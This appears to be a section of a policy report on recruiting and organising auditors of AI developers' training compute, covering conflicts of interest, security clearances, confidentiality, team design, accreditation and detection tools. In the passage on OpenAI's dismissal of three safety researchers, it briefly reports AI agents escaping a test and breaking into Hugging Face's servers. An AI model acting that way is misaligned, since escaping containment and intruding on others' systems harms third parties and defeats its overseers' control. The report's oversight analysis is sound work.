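A public register of auditors' ties is cheap and excludes nobody, but its usefulness depends on the questions auditors are asked. The current standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in its *Governance* that it founded and chairs this network. AEF-1's employment question is whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. As Bak-Coleman points out, someone who left such a company last month or has a job offer from one can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which ought to cover such cases, but a specific question is much harder to overlook.

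Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the payment was undisclosed and about $24 if it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the payment didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Valuing coins is very different from auditing compute, but the result is a good reason not to treat a completed disclosure form as a solution.

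Auditors discussing a job with a company they audit should step aside as well as disclose the talks. The American accountants' code requires auditors who discuss a job with a client to tell their firm and leave the engagement. If an embedded team has only one cluster engineer, that engineer's recusal leaves the team without cluster expertise. One spare cluster engineer and one spare training specialist, shared among six teams, would cost about $1.5 million a year at METR's pay. Recusal also doesn't cover auditors who hope for an offer but haven't yet talked to anyone, and only a bar on taking the job can address their conflict of interest.

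Rotating auditors limits friendships that form during the work. US rules make the lead partner of a listed company's audit step down after five years, and inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear plants move on after at most seven. Changing the whole audit firm would add little work. If ten developers each changed firms every five years, repeating 60 days of setup for two of them a year would take 120 person-days, or 3% of the 4,000 in the periodic case. But there may be no second firm. A single audit body would have to rotate people instead. With about four specialists per skill, past jobs and friendships could rule out two of them for a given developer before rotation starts.

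### Independence rules in the American draft bill

Section 112 of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would require an applicant for an audit license to show that it is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", and would require the director of CAISI to revoke the license if a material change compromises that independence. Licensed auditors would report where their funding comes from and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. The lead partner would sign each report and certify that the organization is free from conflicts of interest.

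The draft leaves later regulations to define a conflict of interest. It sets no cooling-off period, no ban on holding equity and no limit on how long one auditor may serve a developer. If the director reads the standard of independence from the whole industry literally, an audit firm that earns all its fees from developers might fail it, even though the draft has developers hire the auditors.

Timing limits what the regulations could add. Large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the act's passage, and section 112 expires two years after that deadline unless Congress renews it. An engineer who left a developer at the deadline and faced a two-year bar would become eligible just as the section expired. The draft also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves willful misconduct, so the threat of lawsuits would do little to keep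 them honest. The main sanction for a conflicted auditor is losing its license, which depends on the director noticing the conflict.

### The dispute over METR's independence

These questions have become a public argument over METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answered that it is not.

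Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some developers' staff. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would fail that standard. The other objections are that about 35 people can't watch a company with thousands of employees, that METR accepts valuable free use of developers' models, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a program of the research organization RAND back to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but concedes there is no proof.

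Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader version of the funding argument. Investors in AI companies finance charities, the charities finance evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept this if the companies were BP and Shell. These connections don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman more or less accepts this, saying that the argument is about the structure and how it looks, not anyone's intentions.

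METR reduces conflicts of interest where it can and says its reports disclose the rest. It says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Under its policy, staff write down the details of each conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has also been more modest about its role than Amodei was. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

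The Anthropic assessment of November 2026 tested this approach. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the AEF-1 checklist recorded that nobody worked for both sides. His evidence is METR's own disclosure section, so METR didn't hide the talks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR deserves credit for that candor, but the evaluator would have left the engagement under the accountants' code.

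Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal power, and METR's disclosures don't change that. The objection about social ties is strong for safety assessments, which depend so heavily on judgment that readers have to trust the assessors. A compute figure is easier to recheck. If METR staff audited Anthropic's training compute, a cluster engineer and an accountant with no ties to either organization could recalculate the total from the same logs and review each decision to leave something out, perhaps in ten days. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the result. That would cost METR little, and METR would no longer have to judge for itself how its conflicts look to a reasonable outsider.

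## Meeting security clearance and confidentiality requirements

An auditor with no ties to a developer still can't start work until the developer, and sometimes a government, grants access to the developer's records. Those records contain some of the AI industry's most valuable secrets, and most of the rules that protect them exclude some candidates.

### What an auditor would see

Anthropic gives compute and training information as its examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. The table shows why a competitor would want this information.

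| Secret | What an outsider could learn from it | Who wants it protected | Method that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and length of the run | How big a run the developer can afford and when its next model may appear | Developer, cloud provider | Hardware |
| Utilization | How good the developer's training software is | Developer | Hardware |
| Cluster location and layout | Where to break in or cut the power | Site owner, government | Hardware |
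| Active parameters | Roughly what each answer costs to produce | Developer | Parameter |
| Training tokens | How much data the developer collected or generated | Developer | Parameter |

The locations of very large sites are hardly secret, since Epoch AI maps 99 of them, but information about which customer ran which job there is usually confidential.

An exact compute total can also reveal how much data a model was trained on. Anyone who knows that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and has 405 billion parameters can divide the compute by six times the parameter count and get 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta published all three figures, but if a developer kept them secret, an exact total in an audit report would let anyone who later learned the parameter count work out the token count too. A report that only places the model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP avoids most of this problem and still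 establishes which rules apply.

The hardware method exposes less than the parameter method, because someone can count chips and read meters without learning how the model is built. A developer therefore has little reason to object to an emissions verifier in the server hall, but much more reason to object when a training specialist who recently left a competitor asks for the architecture files. If the law required only the hardware estimate, recruiters could hire more freely, but auditors could no longer compare the two estimates. A reasonable compromise is to require the parameter estimate only for runs near a threshold, where a factor-of-two error matters.

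### When an auditor needs a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information. Trade secrets aren't classified, so most compute auditors could work without a clearance.

The US executive order of June 2026 complicates this because it uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. If that threshold depends partly on compute, an auditor without a clearance could still certify a run's total compute and leave a cleared official to compare it with the threshold. But the auditor wouldn't know which runs were close to the threshold, so couldn't reserve full audits for them. The official could tell the team which runs to audit in full, but after a few years the list of those runs would show roughly where the threshold is.

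Auditors would also need clearances if a developer runs classified work for a government on some of its chips. An uncleared auditor would see the chip-hours spent on that work as a possible undeclared training run. One cleared team member could inspect the classified jobs and report only how many chip-hours they took. A team that receives intelligence about hidden clusters would need a cleared member too.

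The United States and Britain have quite different rules. The times and costs below are approximate and date from 2025.

| Clearance | Citizenship and residence | Typical time | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | US citizens, with rare exceptions | Four to five months | A few hundred dollars |
| US Top Secret | US citizens | About eight months | Nearly $6,000 |
| UK Security Check | No general nationality bar, usually five years' residence | About five weeks | At most a few hundred pounds |
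| UK Developed Vetting | Usually ten years' residence, and many posts are for British citizens only | Four to five months | About £1,000 |

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor anyone applying for an American security clearance. A private audit firm also needs its own clearance, and officials examine any foreign ownership when deciding whether to grant it. Britain's residence rule can be an unexpected obstacle for some applicants, such as a British engineer who has spent the past five years at a developer in San Francisco.

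### How a clearance rule shrinks a hiring class

Suppose a US body offers jobs to 22 people, eight of them specialists in training methods or cluster operation, and requires a Top Secret clearance for everyone. If half of the specialists and 85% of the others are US citizens, that leaves four specialists and 12 others. The figure for specialists is a guess, but the think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States, and some of the rest will have become citizens. If 3% of the remaining candidates take another job each month, 78% will be left after eight months, or about three specialists and nine others.

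To end up with all eight specialists, the recruiter would need to start with about 20, nearly as many as it needs to fill the 14 other posts. Few recruiters could find 20. The wait also costs far more than the background check, unless the body has unclassified work for the people waiting. Paying 16 people for eight months at the average salary in the compromise budget comes to almost $3 million. If the wait were five weeks, as it is for the British Security Check, the same class would lose only about one person in thirty.

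Getting security clearances for a few team members makes more sense than clearing the whole team. Some staff at the US energy laboratories already hold clearances, so borrowing one of these employees may be the quickest way to fill a post that requires clearance.

US law generally forbids employers to favor citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, so an audit firm can't hire only citizens as a precaution. Its job advertisements should therefore say which posts need a clearance and why.

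### Export controls and auditors from several countries

US export rules can restrict foreign staff even when nothing is classified. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and the employer may need a license first. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

Most compute records probably fall outside the rule, because scheduler logs and power readings don't explain how to design or make a chip, but unpublished documents from the chip's manufacturer might be covered. A rule from January 2025 would also have controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. If a similar rule returned, a team with foreign members would find it harder to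 re-run a few training steps, because that requires loading the model's weights.

International audits raise a bigger problem, since a developer may have to report the same compute figure to regulators in Brussels, Washington and London. If each government accepted only its own nationals as auditors, covering five skills with one person each would take 15 people instead of five, and the developer would have to show its secrets to all of them. Allies can reduce this duplication by recognizing each other's auditors, much as the United States and Britain already accept each other's clearances for some joint work. Rivals are unlikely to do this, but they might agree on a mixed team that checks only records of chips, hours and power, which reveal the least about the model.

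### Nondisclosure agreements and work on the developer's devices

Developers usually protect trade secrets with a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which the auditor promises not to reveal or use what the developer shows them. Requiring one rules out almost no job candidates. But the protection is weak, because a developer has to discover a leak and then prove it, and an auditor who later joins a competitor will still know what a good utilization figure looks like.

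A badly written confidentiality agreement can also stop an auditor from reporting problems. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An auditor's contract should go further and let the regulator see every working paper, because a dispute over which operations count may not look like a violation.

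Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the records on their own premises. Anthropic gave METR's staff company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a secure environment on site.

When an auditor works on a developer's laptop, the developer can usually see what the auditor opens, so it has to hand over the sealed logs before sampling starts. The audit file is a harder problem because, if it stays on the developer's machines, the developer controls access to the evidence in any later dispute. A regulator should therefore hold an encrypted copy.

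### Keeping rival developers' secrets apart

An audit firm needs several clients to avoid depending on one, and in a market this small those clients compete with each other. An auditor could reveal one client's confidential information to another even without intending to, because much of an auditor's judgment comes from work for other clients. For example, an auditor who has seen similar clusters reach 38% utilization will rightly question a claim of 20%, but explaining why would reveal a competitor's performance.

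METR already works with rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and approved the disclosures of its non-public information in the public one. METR said it had noted in the public report every redaction that mattered to the conclusions.

METR (2026) lists six levels of sensitivity in its confidentiality rules. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. New employees go through background checks and practice answering awkward questions. METR warns staff about slips that are easy to miss, such as naming a client in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. It also warns them against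 betting on prediction markets about topics where they may have inside knowledge.

Compute auditors could copy most of this, but complete isolation takes more people. In the periodic case, separate four-person teams for ten developers would require 40 auditors instead of 22, and each auditor would have audit work for only 100 of 180 available days a year. In the embedded case, each of the six developers already has its own team of six, so isolation requires no extra auditors unless someone falls ill. Periodic audits could use fewer people by isolating only the training specialists, who see the most valuable secrets.

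A firm can also split an audit so that no one person sees everything. One auditor could establish the chip-hours, another could work out the parameter estimate on the developer's computer, and the lead auditor could receive only the two totals. However, the auditors could then miss a circular utilization figure. At least one person has to see how the developer arrived at the inputs to both totals, and that person should face the strictest limits on moving between audit firms and developers.

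A shared auditor is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time and treated both incidents as near-misses. A successful attacker might get several developers' secrets at once, which is the best argument for leaving raw records on the developers' own machines.

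### How access works at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. That can matter in work like METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, for which METR reviewed internal data that included training compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also held about 15 interviews and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks. That is roughly 140 person-days, so the 100 days assumed for a compute audit look about right, though METR was answering a broader question.

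METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

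A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to one of its risk reports and judged them justified on balance. The two cases aren't fully comparable, but together they suggest that redactions become more damaging as evaluators see more of the important information.

Heavy redaction makes a compute audit less useful, but it does less damage than it would to a risk assessment, because the audit's conclusion is one number or a range and a regulator can check the full file. The reasoning about what to count still needs to be public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. If one firm counts the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning and another doesn't, nobody will notice unless both publish their counting rules, which they could do without revealing any figures.

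OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders less freedom. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a defined piece of work. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site.

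OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but researchers told NPR that the company's new AI safety program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. By 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

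Apollo could make that complaint publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Compute auditors need the same right so that readers can tell how much a finding covers. A report of no undeclared runs means little if the auditors saw the logs of only two clusters out of five.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who will explain the records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

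OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

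The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says it had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny leaking to the press and say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

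OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and employees who work with auditors have more chances to do so than most. The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the firings to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. METR's work didn't end, since it was among the four assessors in November. Apollo's complaint suggests that the fear of restrictions was more realistic, although nothing connects the complaint to the firings.

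Staff may become more cautious whichever account is true. A cluster engineer who remembers the case might send every question about a job label to the legal department, and an answer that takes ten minutes in conversation could take a week. Five such delays would use up a five-week audit. A written list of the records and topics employees may discuss would help, as would private interviews and a duty to tell the regulator when a developer dismisses an auditor's contact during or soon after an audit. OpenAI's protocols include a section on discussions with employees, so the company evidently sees a need for some rules.

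### How limits on auditors affect recruitment

Accountants and emissions verifiers already keep clients' secrets and rarely publish, so strict confidentiality would deter few of them. Cluster engineers might not mind much either, as long as they can describe their work to future employers in general terms.

Academics have more to lose, because universities judge them by what they publish. An assistant professor who spends a year on audits and has nothing to publish from them may have damaged their career. People who leave developers to inform the public could also refuse a job that forbids them to describe the evidence. Clearances can add a lifelong restriction, since Americans given access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit any related writing for government review until they die.

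Limits on an auditor's next job, such as a cooling-off period, mostly deter people who expect to return to a developer. These are often the same training specialists whose number a citizenship rule would halve in the example above. If a third of the remaining four refused because of the publishing rules and another third because of the job limits, one or two would be left.

An audit body can't remove all these limits, but it can shorten some. The size of a cluster is much less useful to a competitor after two years, so confidentiality for such figures could expire then unless the developer shows a reason to extend it. Auditors could publish their methods right away, using invented numbers, so an academic could get a paper from the first year. The developer should have to propose each redaction within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, so it can't delay a report until the auditor has moved on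 to other work.

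## Assembling and training the first audit teams

Candidates who meet the conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules still have to work as a team. Six people can cover every step of a first audit, and most of them can work on it part-time.

### Six people for one audit

The table divides the 100 person-days assumed for a periodic audit among the six. The split is a guess that will probably change after the first few audits.

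| Team member | Days | Work | Records this person may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor, from financial auditing or emissions verification | 30 | Scope of the count, sampling, comparison of the two estimates, report | All of them, on the developer's premises |
| First cluster engineer | 20 | Chips and hours, speed and utilization | Scheduler logs, chip counters, storage logs |
| Second cluster engineer | 15 | Test run, cloud providers' records, repeat of the first engineer's main calculation | The same, plus cloud bills |
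| Former developer employee | 10 | Parameter estimate, set questions about training phases | Architecture files and token counts for the declared run |
| Metering specialist | 10 | Energy use | Meters, utility invoices, power logs |
| Investigator | 15 | Undeclared runs | Chip purchases, cluster lists, tips, interviews |

The lead auditor handles the evidence and sampling, so the team can include a second cluster engineer. Utilization is easy to get wrong without noticing, so the second engineer recalculates it from the raw logs. The former developer employee should come from a company other than the one under audit, and someone who left recently would join only as a subcontractor.

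An audit on this plan takes about six weeks. In the first week, the lead auditor agrees on the counting rules with the regulator and takes a sealed copy of the logs. Over the next three weeks, the engineers work out the hardware estimate and the former developer employee the parameter estimate. They shouldn't tell each other their totals until both have submitted them, because whoever finishes second could easily adjust an assumption to match. In the last two weeks, the team explains any gap between the estimates, follows up the investigator's findings and lets the developer correct factual errors in the draft.

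The lead auditor signs the report. Brundage and colleagues want that person to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work, and cite evidence that requiring a signature has improved financial audits. They also point out that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. This would be harder if each specialist signed a separate conclusion for the regulator.

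An employer should hire by role rather than in teams of six, because the roles take different amounts of time. Based on the days in the table, 40 audits a year would require about seven lead auditors, eight cluster engineers, three or four investigators, two or three metering specialists, and two or three former developer staff. Three former developer staff would be safer than two, since none of them can audit their old employer.

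### A small public team that hires specialists

A regulator could instead employ six permanent staff (two lead auditors, two cluster engineers, an investigator and a training specialist) and hire other specialists by the day. The six would have 1,080 audit days a year between them, enough for ten audits. For 40 audits, the regulator would have to buy another 2,920 days, almost three-quarters of the work, and its own staff would mostly supervise contractors.

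The public team doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can choose a specialist who has no conflict of interest with the developer being audited. It also keeps the audit files when a contractor moves on. A private team can more easily afford cluster engineers, and its members should get faster because they work together on every audit.

Another argument for private teams applies in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies, so its proposed clearinghouse would assign private auditors instead of doing the audits itself. But the industry fee that funds the clearinghouse would be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to join.

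The public team looks like the better choice for the EU, at least at first, because the Commission can already appoint experts and may have only a few disputed figures to settle each year. In the United States, private teams assigned by a neutral body look safer.

A second opinion is useful under either design. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks developers to embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ. Thirty compute auditors couldn't form several full teams for every developer, but one engineer from another firm could recalculate a disputed total.

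### What accountants and engineers have to learn

The first audit body will probably have to write its own course. Research with the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that firms train AI auditors in-house because existing courses are expensive or of little practical use. It also found that AI auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society. Even a good general course would therefore spend time on a skill that compute auditors don't need.

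Accountants could start with four weeks of classes, where they would calculate both estimates for published models, identify the number format and trace a released model back through its checkpoints and merges. They could then spend two weeks helping to run a small cluster, where they would see jobs fail and restart under new job numbers. Two supervised audits of six weeks each would bring the training to a little over four months.

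Engineers could start with three weeks of training in the counting rules and evidence, followed by one supervised audit. They need to learn to leave logs unrepaired, record who supplied each file, and choose a sample before seeing the results. They also need to write findings that a stranger can check. An engineer who thinks the claimed utilization is too high, for example, should report that the developer claimed 40% but the counters showed 31% on seven randomly chosen days, explain the calculation, and state that the lower figure would reduce the hardware estimate by about 22%.

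These training times are assumptions, so candidates should have to pass a practical test however long they have trained. The best test is to audit a run whose compute the examiners already know. An unpublished run from a university supercomputing center would work better than Apertus, the open Swiss model, because Apertus's parameter and token counts are public and candidates could look up the answer.

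Examiners could also create their own test. Renting 64 H100s for a week at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $21,500 and provide roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization. The examiners could hide a second training run among the declared jobs, delete part of a log and include a circular utilization figure. To pass, candidates would have to come within perhaps 15% of the true total, find the hidden run and leave a file that lets someone else reproduce the result within a day.

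Two teams should sometimes audit the same run independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of repetition as a way to inspect auditors' work. If the teams' compute totals fall just above and just below the EU threshold, better training might not help, and the regulator may need to make the counting rules more precise.

### Accreditation in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered program in which the basic accreditation covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Their suggested endorsements include cybersecurity and the evaluation of models' capabilities, but not training compute. This is a little surprising, because they want auditors at the highest levels of assurance to use compute accounting to find important models that a developer hasn't shown them. A compute endorsement would fit easily into their program, and the practical test could serve as its exam.

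The UK government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying audit processes, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals, possibly auditors, because it thought the market was too immature for the other two approaches. It also warned that certifying processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Starting with individuals makes sense for compute audits too, because an examiner can test whether a person finds a hidden training run before anyone agrees on a standard process.

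Progress since then has been slow. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the government announced a consortium in June 2026, led by BCS, Britain's professional body for IT. Its members include the national accreditation service and the National Physical Laboratory, which could help set how much error to allow in compute figures. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process and a list of the information auditors need. techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* calls this work the building blocks for a future certification scheme. BCS still lists whether to use certification or registration as a question to explore.

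American states are also acting on AI audits, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes. Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of auditor licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, on standards for verification organizations, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

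Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up the registry by 1 January 2029 and that unregistered people can't carry out covered audits from that date. The laws cover assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. It isn't clear whether this includes checking a compute figure, although that figure helps determine which companies California's frontier AI law applies to. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian regime. Compute auditors have some reason to worry too, since they may need accreditation in several places to check the same figure.

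None of these schemes yet tests whether someone can calculate training compute. An audit body that starts work in 2027 should therefore use its own test and help its auditors register wherever the law later requires them to.

### From six auditors to about 30

Suppose the first six auditors have passed the test and another six join every six months. Ten percent of the staff leave at the end of each half-year, or roughly a fifth each year. New auditors train for six months, and each takes up 25 days of an experienced colleague's time. A trained auditor has 90 days for audits in each half-year, and an audit takes 100 person-days.

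| Year | Joined | Left | Auditors at the end | Audits completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 28 | 40 |

The body does not reach the periodic case's 40 audits a year until the third year. Its net growth of about seven people a year is close to METR's recent pace, so the schedule is demanding but not unrealistic.

Hiring faster at the start wouldn't help much. In the first six months, the original six auditors have 540 audit days and spend 150 on training, which leaves time for fewer than four audits. If the six newcomers each need two supervised audits, every audit already has three trainees.

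The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Auditors after three years | Audits in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 40 |
| 20% leave every six months | 19 | 28 |
| Training takes a year | 28 | 28 |
| Only three join every six months | 16 | 24 |
| An audit takes 200 person-days | 28 | 20 |

The size of the workforce depends mostly on the hiring rate, while the length of an audit has the most effect on how much work the auditors can do. The body will know roughly how long an audit takes after the first two or three, but it can't be sure how many people it will hire next year. If half the recruits fail the practical test and leave, that has the same effect as halving recruitment, so the body will be most tempted to make the test easier when it is already behind schedule.

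### Work that AI tools can take over

Nobody can read all the data from a large cluster. Nine readings per chip every second, on the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, would come to about 850 billion in 67 days. AI tools can search such data for gaps, match jobs that restarted under new names and reconcile chip-hours with invoices. If the tools halved the two engineers' 35 days per audit, 40 audits a year would take 18 auditors instead of 22.

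Tools can also help find undeclared training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings don't reveal the model or its data. The method works partly because training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as using the model to process it.

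Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training runs that used several chips. In the hardest tests, the disguises were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and it detected only 43% to 87% of training that used a disguise it hadn't seen before. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so the classifier's performance on a cluster of thousands is still uncertain.

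These results hold only if nobody can forge the readings. A developer controls the software that reports them on its own cluster, and Rahman and Tajdari say tamper-resistant hardware would be needed. The classifier would be more useful when a developer rents chips, because the cloud provider then controls that software.

Engineers would still have to check what the classifier flags, because it misclassified about 3% of other work as training. If a developer used 100 million chip-hours to serve users, that error rate would wrongly flag about 3 million chip-hours, more than two-fifths of the amount needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run at 40% utilization. The real number could be much lower, because the classifier made no errors on undisguised work when its training data included that kind of chip.

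The classifier also doesn't calculate FLOP or determine which compute counts. It will probably label the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning as inference, so in the earlier example, an auditor who relied on that label would leave out more than half the total.

People still have to do some of the work for other reasons. A tool can analyze only the logs it receives, so someone has to visit the site and find out whether there are others. An employee with a tip may want to know who will protect them before saying much. Someone also has to sign the report and risk losing their accreditation if it is careless.

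### Using tools made by the audited companies

The best AI models come from the same few companies that compute auditors would check. If auditors used Anthropic's model to analyze OpenAI's logs on Anthropic's servers, they would give a competitor some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. Using OpenAI's own model would avoid this but could show OpenAI what the auditors suspect. The model might also be biased toward its maker. Auditors can test for this by giving it the same records twice, with the company names swapped the second time.

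A safer approach is to have the model write the analysis software without seeing any confidential records. The auditors can test the software on a training run with planted errors, have an engineer read the code, and then use it on the developer's premises. If they need a model to read the records, they can run an open-weight model on their own machines. It may be some months behind the best models, but matching job numbers doesn't require the best one.

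Britain has set up an £11 million fund for new ways of assessing AI systems, which could help fund independent tools. Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for their test workloads, so an audit body could build and retrain its own classifier. It should keep that classifier private, because detection was weakest against workloads disguised using inside knowledge of the classifier.

### Common failures and their signs

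Timesheets can show that a signatory didn't do the work. If the plan gives the lead auditor 30 days but they recorded only three, or if they signed on the day the file arrived, the regulator should ask them to explain the utilization figure without a specialist in the room. If they have to call the subcontractor to answer, the subcontractor probably did the audit and the lead auditor only signed it.

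Some engineers find real problems but can't document them. Their evidence may be a screenshot, or a log they cleaned up without keeping the original. A developer can easily dispute such a finding even if it is correct. Asking an engineer from another team to reproduce the number from the file within a day would expose poor documentation early. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June draft, lists poor documentation among the grounds for suspending an auditor's registration.

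Warning signs that accreditation has come before competence are that the number of certificates grows much faster than the number of completed audits, almost nobody fails, and the exam has only written questions. Desai suggests using accreditation to verify competence, but an accreditation body can't do that until it has assessors who could pass the practical test themselves.

Mistakes are harder to notice when every auditor learned the work at the same developer, because the auditors will tend to agree with one another. They may use that company's names for the training phases, request only the records it keeps and treat its way of counting reinforcement learning compute as normal. An audit body can limit this by taking no more than a third of its training specialists from one company and having each recruit do supervised audits at two other companies. It should also be wary of free training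 from a developer, which would be welcome in the first year but could teach every new auditor to leave out the same operations.
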